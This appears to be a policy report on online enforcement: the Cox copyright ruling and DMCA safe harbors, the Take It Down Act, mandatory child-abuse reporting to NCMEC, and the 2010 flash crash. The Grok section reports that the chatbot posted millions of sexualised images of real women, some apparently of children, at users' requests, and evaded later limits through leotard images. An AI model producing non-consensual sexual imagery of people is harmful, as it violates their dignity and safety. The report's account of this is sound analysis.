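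Cox said it sent a warning after the second notice about an account, then suspended service until the subscriber responded, and considered closing the account after 13 notices. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox argued, using its own figure, that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. Counting account closures alone would miss any such effect.

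Lower courts had found that Cox lacked a reasonable repeat-infringer policy, so it couldn't use the safe harbor. A jury then awarded the music companies $1 billion.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. Seven justices held that a company is liable for helping someone else infringe (contributory liability) only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough, so even 163,148 notices could not make Cox liable.

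Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the music companies hadn't proved that it intended to help infringers. But she thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily and upset the 1998 bargain. She wrote that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" for what their users do. They would therefore have little reason to follow the steps that earn a safe harbor. According to Mass Law Blog, Cox's lawyer conceded in court that under such a rule the safe harbor would not "do anything at all".

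### Why a company might still act on notices

Some lawyers conclude that takedown notices have lost most of their force. According to Mass Law Blog, a company can now ignore them without facing contributory liability, as long as it doesn't promote infringement. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected the older test, under which a company could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Notices mattered much more under that test because they gave companies knowledge of infringement.

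Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reply that the DMCA is not a dead letter. Section 512 never defined when companies are liable. It offered protection while courts worked out the ordinary rules, and it expressly allows a company outside the safe harbor to argue that it did nothing wrong. They think the decision clearly frees companies that only transmit data, but leaves the position of hosts such as YouTube uncertain. A host that keeps a song online after a specific notice can now argue that it lacked intent, but courts have not decided whether that argument works.

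Their view of search engines is less reassuring for copyright owners. If knowingly linking to a pirated copy doesn't show intent, a search engine may be in much the same position as Cox. Google would then face little risk of contributory liability if it stopped delisting pages.

Companies still have other reasons to act on notices. A company can be liable if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. The Supreme Court did not change that rule, which may apply more readily to a platform that sells advertising around pirated videos than to an internet provider that charges a flat monthly fee. The safe harbor also protects against such claims, and following its steps may cost less than a trial with up to $150,000 per work at stake. Large platforms also have separate duties in Europe, and many depend on licences from the companies that send the notices.

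So far, the large search engines have kept removing pages after the decision. Between early May and late November 2026, Google delisted 2.18 billion of the 3.4 billion addresses reported to it. These figures don't show what smaller hosts or internet providers are doing, and Google may be waiting to see how lower courts apply the ruling.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could make some of the safe harbor's requirements mandatory if companies stop following them. This change could give platforms even more reason to remove lawful material unless Congress also strengthened the penalty for false notices.

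## Intimate images and the 48-hour removal rule

Posting a nude picture of someone without their consent can do lasting harm with a single upload, and nearly every American state has made it a crime. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, point out that these state laws mostly punish the person responsible and do little to get the picture removed. A victim who had taken the picture herself could send a copyright notice, but others had to rely on the platform's goodwill.

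The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Platforms have had to comply with the removal rule since May 2026. By then, image generators could produce fake intimate images of anyone faster than victims could report them.

### From leaked pictures to fabricated ones

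When all intimate pictures were real, an abuser had to get hold of one. That limited the number of possible victims and often gave the police an obvious suspect, such as a former partner. Faking a convincing picture took skill and time, which was another of Surden's latent structural constraints.

Image generators removed both obstacles. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable AI models for making deepfakes, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models the study examined in detail, 96% targeted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers.

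According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), an abuser previously had to find a suitable tool, get a photo of the target, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere else. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, reduced these four steps to one. A user could reply to a woman's holiday photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

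### Grok in January 2026

xAI, the company of Elon Musk that makes Grok and owns X, released the image-editing feature in December 2025. Interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date. In the nine days before, it had posted 311,762.

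The Times and a British nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, separately estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Total images | 4.4 million in nine days | 4.6 million in about 11 days |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| People counted | women | men, women and children |
| Sexualised share | at least 41% | 65% |
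| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times and the center both used AI to classify the images, and the Times also checked a selection by hand. The center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which helps explain its higher share. Neither method could show whether the person in the picture had agreed to it. The center based its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children on 101 found in its sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

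X first threatened its users. TechSpot quoted the company as saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. But the Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, and X would have had to judge each one to enforce that rule.

X then limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January, and on 14 January it stopped everyone from using Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

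Fontana and colleagues collected public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after X's change, and analysed about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of these, Grok had sexualised a real person, apparently without consent. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets. The 3% isn't directly comparable with the January shares because the definitions differ, and some of the fall may be due to a fad passing. Still, X's change probably prevented far more pictures than individual complaints could have removed.

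Regulators moved more slowly. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October. The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act early in the year, and that one was apparently still open in December.

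### What the Act requires

The criminal part of the Take It Down Act took effect immediately. It applies to anyone who knowingly publishes, or threatens to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The image can be real or a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

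"Intimate" in the Act means nudity or sexual acts, so the Act normally doesn't cover a fake bikini picture. It is also unclear who "knowingly" publishes a picture when Grok's own account posts it at a user's request.

The rules for platforms work much like copyright takedown. Suppose a nurse finds an AI-made nude picture of herself on a discussion forum. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), her request must contain four things:

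- her signature, or that of someone she has authorised
- enough information for the forum to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual
- her contact details

The forum then has 48 hours to remove the picture. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, though Orrick says it is unclear what counts as reasonable. If the forum removes the picture in good faith, the Act protects it from lawsuits over the removal, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. If it leaves the picture up, it risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

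The procedure differs from copyright takedown in several ways.

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | promptly | 48 hours |
| Copies covered | those listed in the notice | also known identical copies |
| Right of reply | counter-notice can restore the material | none |
| False claims | damages if the sender knowingly lied | no penalty in the Act |
| Enforcement | copyright owners sue | the FTC acts |

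A copyright owner can sue a platform that ignores their notice, but the Take It Down Act does not let the nurse sue the forum. She can only complain to the FTC, which may not take up her case.

### A test from before the Act

The most direct evidence that legal duties affect removal comes from a 2024 experiment on X by Li and colleagues. They used AI to create nude pictures of five women who did not exist, then used face-recognition and image-search services to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They then reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity, posing each time as the woman in the picture.

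| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Removed within three weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, average about 20 | none removed |
| Action against the five accounts | temporary suspensions | none |

The pictures were the same in both groups, so their content cannot explain the difference. The experiment covered only X, and each post had about eight views, so X might have responded differently to a picture that was spreading. The copyright reports also contained more text, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short version.

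In a separate trial, the researchers reported one of two copies of a picture. X removed only the reported copy, even when the same account had posted both.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law. A victim usually doesn't own the copyright in a picture that someone else took. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture, so a woman whose former partner is stalking her may not dare to complain.

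The experiment tested X when federal law did not require it to act on nudity reports. Repeating the experiment now would show whether the Act has changed how X responds to them. According to The Dallas Express, X has since introduced new reporting tools and says it has invested in automation.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began by sending letters on 11 May 2026 to remind at least 15 large technology companies of the coming deadline. On 19 May it opened a website for complaints about platforms. The next day it warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photos, that they appeared to lack a proper removal process. In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. It had apparently not announced a lawsuit under the Act by early December.

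Criminal enforcement is further along. In April 2026 James Strahler, an Ohio man, became what prosecutors believe is the first person convicted under the Act (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, 2026, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*). He had sent real and AI-generated nude images to at least six women as part of a harassment campaign, and had posted AI-made sexual images of boys from his community. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Most of that sentence probably reflects his other crimes, which included cyberstalking. Federal prosecutors in New York had announced two more arrests under the Act in May.

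Strahler's victims could identify him, and the case still took local police, the FBI and federal prosecutors well over a year. Investigators found that he had posted more than 700 images and had another 2,400 on his phone. By the center's estimate, Grok produced as many sexualised images as those two sets combined about every 16 minutes in early January.

The threat of prosecution seems to have had little effect on websites that specialise in such material. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied two events that came within about a week of each other. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known deepfake sites, shut down after a service provider cut it off. The study tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025 and used their sections for other kinds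 of pornography to estimate what would have happened without the two events.

Deepfake activity stayed at or above the expected level on all three sites, and the researchers found no sign of takedowns. Some of the growth may have come from users who moved from MrDeepfakes, so total activity did not necessarily rise. Two of the three sites already had more deepfake-related posts than MrDeepfakes, which limited what closing it could achieve. The data end eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so they show only that the new criminal offense and the closure did not deter people.

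### Why hash matching misses a new picture

The duty to remove identical copies spares the nurse from reporting the same picture repeatedly. Platforms can find the copies with hash matching, which compares files by their digital fingerprints and which some platforms already use for copyrighted works. Li and colleagues mention StopNCII, a service that lets several platforms block the same pictures. The victim's device computes the fingerprint, so she doesn't have to send the picture to anyone.

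The simplest kind of fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but perceptual hashing tolerates small changes. In one basic version, software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, giving 64 digits. If a platform treats two pictures as copies when no more than eight digits differ, it would catch a resized copy, which might differ in two, but miss a cropped or mirrored copy, which might differ in 20.

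A newly generated picture of the nurse in another pose and another room is not a copy, and its fingerprint would probably differ from the first picture's in about half the digits, as with any two unrelated pictures. If the platform loosened its limit enough to catch the new picture, it would also block a huge number of innocent ones. An edit that changes only her clothes might still match, because most of the grid stays the same.

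The Act requires platforms to look for known identical copies, but not for new variants. The nurse therefore has to find and report each new picture herself, while an abuser can make another in seconds. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok users often asked for one small change after another, so a single conversation can produce several different pictures.

To catch new variants automatically, a platform would have to recognise the woman instead of the picture. It would have to run face recognition on uploads, including those of people unconnected to the case, and the results still wouldn't show whether she had consented.

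### False requests and a single enforcer

Free-speech advocates expect that platforms will remove lawful material, either by mistake or because someone lied in a request. As with copyright notices, a platform has little reason to check a request before acting on it, but this rule gives the person who posted the image no right of reply.

Some false requests should be easy to spot. If a politician tries to remove a critical article that contains no nude picture, a moderator can see that the Act doesn't apply. Adult performers are more vulnerable to false requests, because they publish nude pictures of themselves on purpose and a moderator can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. Somebody posing as a performer could have her work removed, and she would have to persuade the platform to restore it.

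Victims' advocates also have doubts. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American organisation that campaigns against this kind of abuse, welcomed the new crime but warned that the removal procedure was open to misuse and might not help victims. Li Qiwei, who led the X experiment, thinks the legal pressure could work but could also cause "collateral damage", according to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

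The main argument for accepting this risk is that platforms have no other way to learn that a picture is non-consensual. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, by a researcher who studies nudify apps, makes this point and adds that many victims live in fear that anyone who looks them up online will find the pictures. The post also calls for platforms to publish figures on the requests they receive. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how many requests are false.

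The FTC says the Act covers messaging services, and the Act makes no exception for end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages. A company that uses it can act on a picture that a recipient reports but cannot search other people's messages for copies. Critics fear that the rule will push companies to weaken their encryption.

Since only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, critics also worry that it will do so selectively, sparing companies on good terms with the government. President Trump added to this concern in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself. The FTC says it is monitoring compliance, and its chairman has said platforms have no more excuses. But the FTC did not name the 12 companies it warned in May, so outsiders have little evidence by which to judge the agency's enforcement.

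The Act also leaves most of the work to victims. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), based on interviews with 13 victims, found platforms' reporting processes "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". Even finding the right form can be hard. Indicator reported that ads for paid removal services can push it down in search results.

### Banning the tool

An ex ante rule for image generators could stop a picture before anyone has to report it, but the Take It Down Act contains no such rule. The FTC warned the nudify sites about their removal process, and a site that fixes that process may be able to keep making fake nude images of people. If the site sends each picture privately to the customer and hosts nothing, the removal duty may have little effect.

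The European Union has gone further by banning AI nudification tools. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, so it is too early to know how well it works. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or should first have enforced the ones it had. In her view, the Digital Services Act's duty to deal with systemic risks should already have helped prevent the Grok scandal.

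In the United States, Minnesota has passed its own ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, thinks xAI is right because the law is far too broad. Such laws are hard to draft because the same software can digitally undress a stranger and edit an ordinary photo. People can get around a narrow ban with small changes, much as Grok users moved from bikinis to leotards, but a broad ban can also prohibit lawful art or satire.

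Bans should work best on companies like xAI, which can change a tool for all its users at once and have money to lose. They will do less about software that people run themselves. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone. A government can order a website to stop offering a model but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

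## Mandatory reports of child sexual abuse material

The Take It Down Act leaves victims to find and report pictures themselves, but US federal law requires companies to report any child sexual abuse material they learn of on their services. The law defines this material as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run since 1998. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Software can send a report in milliseconds, but police can take months to investigate one.

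### A duty to report but not to look

A file-storage company that discovers an illegal picture in a customer's account must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. NCMEC tries to work out where the customer is and passes the report to the police there. In the United States, the report often goes to one of 61 regional task forces, which can investigate it, hand it to local police or drop it.

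Companies don't have to search for such pictures, but many do, often with hash matching. If Congress made them search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, which usually needs a warrant to search private files.

Once a company has found possible child sexual abuse material, it has good reason to report even doubtful cases. It faces a fine of up to $1 million if it knowingly and willfully fails to report, but no similar penalty for a useless report. Congress specified in 2018 that the facts in a report are at the "sole discretion of the provider", according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. A company can therefore meet its legal duty with a report that omits the customer's location.

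If a moderator can't tell whether the person in a picture is 17 or 19, not reporting it is probably not a willful violation. But reporting the picture takes the company almost no effort, and the police have to do the work of checking it.

The law also gives companies a reason not to search for child sexual abuse material, because a company that never searches has little to report. If Congress punished useless reports, some companies might search less.

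### What the yearly total counts

NCMEC's yearly totals rose steeply until 2023 and then fell by more than 40%.

| Year | Reports to the CyberTipline |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 21.7 million |
| 2021 | 29.4 million |
| 2022 | 32.1 million |
| 2023 | 36.2 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million |

Reports fell by nearly 16 million from 2023 to 2024, but much of the fall came from a change in counting. In 2024 NCMEC began to let companies bundle duplicate reports about the same viral material. If 400 people share one video, a company that used to send 400 reports can now send one. NCMEC said the 20.5 million reports in 2024 covered 29.2 million separate incidents, which would make the fall about 7 million. End-to-end encryption may explain some of the remaining fall.

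Even before bundling, people often misread the total number of reports. In a Stanford Internet Observatory study, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) found that many people who work in child protection were exasperated when others treated 36 million reports as 36 million victims. Hundreds of reports can concern the same offender, and many people share illegal pictures out of outrage or as jokes. But one report can contain many files, so the total understates how much material companies find. In Germany, Meineck (2022) objected in *Das Raunen vom millionenfachen Missbrauch* that politicians were using misleading figures to call for more surveillance while the European Union was considering a plan to scan private messages.

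NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* contains several numbers that are more informative than the total:

- About 77% of the reports concerned users outside the United States, and 9%, or about 2 million, concerned users inside it.
- Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent were unique.
- More than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offence took place.
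- NCMEC flagged more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, or about one in 400.

### The 1.5 million reports linked to AI

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 figure. All the numbers are minimums, so the breakdown doesn't quite add up to the total.

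| Type of report | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or manipulating abuse files with AI, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
| Users uploading images and prompting AI to make abuse material | 30,000 |
| Material that companies found in AI training data | 12,000 |
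| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | 3,000 |

Amazon detected suspected abuse material in datasets for training AI. Its reports made up nearly three-quarters of the AI-linked total, but they aren't evidence that anyone used AI to abuse a child, and they contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. Finding such pictures is still useful, because a company can then keep them out of its models.

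A later version of NCMEC's page *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000" and no longer mentions Amazon's reports. Childlight, a child safety institute, compared this figure with the 4,700 from 2023 and calculated a rise of more than 8,400%, which The Guardian put in a headline in November 2026. The rise would have been about 31,800% with the original 1.5 million, and about 3,800% with only the 182,000 reports of people generating, possessing, altering or trying to make such material.

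All three calculations also depend on how often companies mention AI. The CyberTipline form had no box for AI-made files until October 2023. Childlight itself warned that reporting practices can make it look as if there is a surge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

Judging by file counts, AI does not yet appear to have overwhelmed the system. NCMEC's staff classified about 158,000 images and videos as AI-made between 2023 and 2025, while companies sent 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. The staff probably missed some AI-made files, but they would have had to miss a great many for AI to account for most of the volume.

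The small share may still cause a lot of work. Hash matching lets NCMEC's staff skip pictures they have already labelled, but somebody has to examine each newly generated one and consider whether it shows a real child who needs help.

### Two reports that look the same

For their 2024 study, Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff of NCMEC and online platforms. They also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Their findings therefore come mostly from the experience of people inside the system, and they couldn't measure how many reports deserved more attention.

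Officers told researchers that they received far too many reports, but the researchers concluded that choosing among the reports was the larger problem. An officer may have two reports, each about someone who uploaded one illegal picture. If she investigates both, one may lead nowhere while the other leads to a man who is abusing a child. She could not have known from the reports which to investigate first.

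Some reports are hard to rank because companies leave out important details. Others concern memes that are technically illegal but shared without meaning harm, and companies often fail to tick the box on the form that identifies them. NCMEC could do more to connect reports about the same person, but it had trouble keeping technical staff, whom technology companies often hired away.

Even a complete report may not be enough, because it describes what someone uploaded but not what else that person does. The officer may need several subpoenas or warrants to identify the uploader, and more work to learn whether that person has access to children.

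Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest ranged from 5% to 7.6%. One officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing sexual blackmail. These rates don't mean that police ignored the other reports or that those reports were worthless. A federal employee compared the CyberTipline to an emergency phone line, where many calls don't need to end in prosecution. But interviewees generally believed that more investigations would uncover more abuse.

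Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* recommends that platforms assign engineers to make sure their systems fill in the form properly, and that an organisation other than NCMEC publish a list of the most useful fields. It also recommends that Congress give NCMEC more money for technology and require companies to keep reported material for at least 180 days instead of 90.

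The list would have to come from another organisation because a federal appeals court in 2016 treated NCMEC as part of the government or as acting on its behalf. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, a court might decide that the companies were searching on the government's behalf and exclude the evidence they found. NCMEC has therefore hesitated to put even basic advice in writing.

### When nobody at the company has opened the file

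In June 2015 Google's software matched four attachments in Luke Wilson's email account to pictures that Google employees had judged illegal. Google reported them automatically. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's files, but an investigator in San Diego did, without a warrant. He used descriptions of the pictures to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home, where officers found thousands more. The trial court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

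The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already examined something, police may generally examine it again without a warrant, as long as they don't go further than the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an investigator had gone further because he learned what Wilson's pictures showed, whereas Google's report had given only a general category. A Google employee might have seen another person's copy of the same picture, but the court held that this did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own files. It vacated his conviction. A California state court had approved the same search a year earlier.

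Federal appeals courts still disagree about whether a hash match alone lets police open a file without a warrant. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits say it doesn't, while the Fifth and Sixth say it does. The Eleventh joined the Fifth and Sixth in July 2026 in *United States v. Brillhart*, so an investigator in Miami can open a file immediately when one in San Diego would need a warrant. In April 2026 a defendant asked the Supreme Court to take up the question in *Gasper v. Wisconsin*, after Wisconsin's highest court approved a search of a file that Snapchat's software had flagged.

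A warrant may not be hard to get, since the Second Circuit noted in *United States v. Maher* that a hash match may well provide sufficient grounds for one. An unlawful search also doesn't always ruin the case. In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit ruled that Virginia police had searched a man's files unlawfully, but it let prosecutors use evidence that police found later. Still, someone has to write each application and a judge has to read it before anyone knows whether the file shows a crime or something harmless, such as a meme.

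A company can avoid the problem by having an employee view the file and say so on the form. That costs money, and companies want to spare their staff from looking at such pictures. When companies rely on automation instead, they save themselves work but create more for police and judges.

AI that flags new pictures could make the legal problem worse. A hash match links a file to a picture that a person once examined. If software flags a picture that no employee has ever seen, the argument for opening it without a warrant is probably weaker, even in Miami.

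### The REPORT Act

The U.S. Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024), which became law that May, made four main changes:

- Companies must also report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, which includes grooming and sexual blackmail.
- They must keep reported material for one year, up from 90 days, and may keep it longer to combat child exploitation.
- The maximum fine for a first failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.
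- Contractors that store or process material for NCMEC gained protection from most lawsuits, which should make it easier for NCMEC to use cloud services.

The longer retention period helps officers who need more than 90 days to reach a report. Previously, the company might already have deleted the evidence by then.

The wider duty greatly increased the number of reports. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Reports of online enticement rose by about 158% between 2024 and 2025, to 1.4 million. NCMEC believes the new trafficking figures give a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had rarely reported. Those figures don't measure how much the crime itself has increased.

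The Act raised the penalty for failing to report without requiring reports to be more useful. It also extended the reporting duty to conversations, which are often harder to judge than pictures. For example, an adult who offers to meet a 15-year-old may be a predator or an uncle making ordinary plans.

### The dispute over Meta's tips

In February 2026, investigators in New Mexico testified that many of the tips they get from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are "junk", according to the Guardian article *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ*. The DoJ is the Justice Department, which funds the regional task forces. A New Mexico jury also heard that Meta had allowed groomers to reach children on its platform while sending an overwhelming number of tips, according to MLex, a legal news service.

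Meta defended its work with law enforcement. It has helped NCMEC develop the software through which police receive and sort reports. The law also gives Meta a reason to send doubtful tips, because it could face a large fine for knowingly withholding a required report.

The investigators' testimony is good evidence that useless tips waste their time, but not of what share of Meta's tips are useless nationwide. Meta is not among the 12 companies on NCMEC's 2025 list of those whose reports mostly lacked enough information to locate the offence. The complaint may therefore be more about what Meta chooses to report than about missing locations.

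### Forms, labels, scores and staff

Congress could address the plainest defect by requiring companies to fill in details they already have, such as the internet address from which a customer uploaded a file and the time of the upload. This would probably carry less constitutional risk than telling them what to search for. Companies can also improve their reports without a new law. Amazon's AI services, Grindr and xAI are on NCMEC's list for 2025, but NCMEC says their reports improved significantly in early 2026. Required fields can't supply information that a company never collected, though, and an officer still won't know from them whether the uploader is abusing a child.

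Labels for AI-made material would help officers judge whether they need to look for a child. The report form has had a box for this since October 2023, but by the end of 2025 companies had marked only about 11,000 files, while NCMEC's staff had identified 158,000. A company that runs an image generator should know which pictures its own system made, so a duty to label those seems reasonable. Other companies would have to guess, and a wrong guess could lead police to overlook a real victim.

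An AI label is a poor reason to give a report low priority. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made material in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Childlight recommends separate categories for wholly synthetic pictures, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. These would be more useful to an officer than a single AI label.

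Priority scoring could help task forces choose between similar reports. The task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023, an average of about 15,000 each. Suppose one task force can investigate 1,500 of its 15,000 reports, and 750 of the 15,000 would lead to someone who is abusing a child. If it picks reports at random, it will find about 75 of these people. A score that makes each pick three times as likely to lead to an abuser would raise that to about 225, but the task force would still miss about 525.

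Nobody knows whether a score could do that well. To build and test one, researchers would need to know which past reports led to abusers, but police don't have to tell NCMEC what became of a report. Grossman and colleagues recommended research partnerships that would connect reports to arrests and identified victims. A score would also work better if companies filled in the form properly, because gaps in the reports would make it less accurate.

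Hiring more investigators would help regardless of how well the scoring works. In the example, doubling the staff would raise the number found from 75 to 150 without a score, and from 225 to 450 with one. More staff would also help with warrants, which better forms can't always avoid. But one officer told the researchers, "We aren't going to arrest our way out of the problem", and Congress has been slow to add money. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) reported that in July 2024 a Senate committee proposed raising grants for missing and exploited children by $4 million, to $107 million, while the House version kept funding level. The Senate's increase would have been about 4%, while reports of online enticement more than doubled.

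## High-speed trading: limits that act before and during a trade

Software can do great harm on a stock exchange within minutes, so a fine the following year comes too late to limit the damage, however well staffed the agency is. Financial regulators such as the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore rely heavily on controls set in advance. Some reject an order before it reaches the market, and others stop trading when prices move too fast. These regulators have an advantage over the agencies that pursue robocallers, because nearly all trading goes through registered firms that can be located and have money to pay fines.

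### Orders, cancellations and the order book

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain number of shares, usually at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the exchange's computer keeps the order in a list called the order book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. Suppose the book for one company looks like this:

| Buyers offer | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
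|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 300 | $20.02 | 200 |
| $19.99 | 500 | $20.03 | 400 |
| $19.95 | 1,000 | $20.10 | 900 |

A market is liquid when the order book holds enough orders to absorb a large sale without much change in price. In a liquid market, a trader who sells 1,000 shares at once might get $20.00 for the first 300, $19.99 for the next 500 and $19.95 for the last 200. If the buyers at $19.99 and $19.95 had cancelled a moment earlier, he would have had to sell the other 700 shares for whatever the next buyer offered, perhaps $15.

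In algorithmic trading, software decides when to send orders, at what price and in what size. A pension fund may use it to sell a large holding in small pieces over a day. High-frequency trading firms use software that reacts within thousandths of a second. They trade very often and seldom hold large positions for long. Many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy a share at, say, $20.00 and sell it at $20.02, and earn the difference. Whenever the price moves, they have to cancel their orders and send new ones, so most orders on a modern exchange are cancelled without any wrongdoing.

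Market rules developed when people shouted or phoned their orders. A supervisor could often catch a mistake before it did much damage, and an investigator could check the brokers' records and ask a trader what he had intended. For decades brokers answered such enquiries on forms known as blue sheets, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The electronic version, which dates from the late 1980s, is still in use but covers only completed trades, not orders that a trader placed and then cancelled.

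Trading software can send thousands of orders before a supervisor notices the first, and its programmer may never have had any particular trade in mind.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010), and then regained much of the loss. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a joint report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of the report.

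The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt, and the volume of outstanding E-Mini buy orders had fallen by more than half since the morning. A mutual fund company then set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price.

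| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms, which had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses the E-Mini for five seconds |
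| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| about 2:51 | The fund's algorithm stops selling |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

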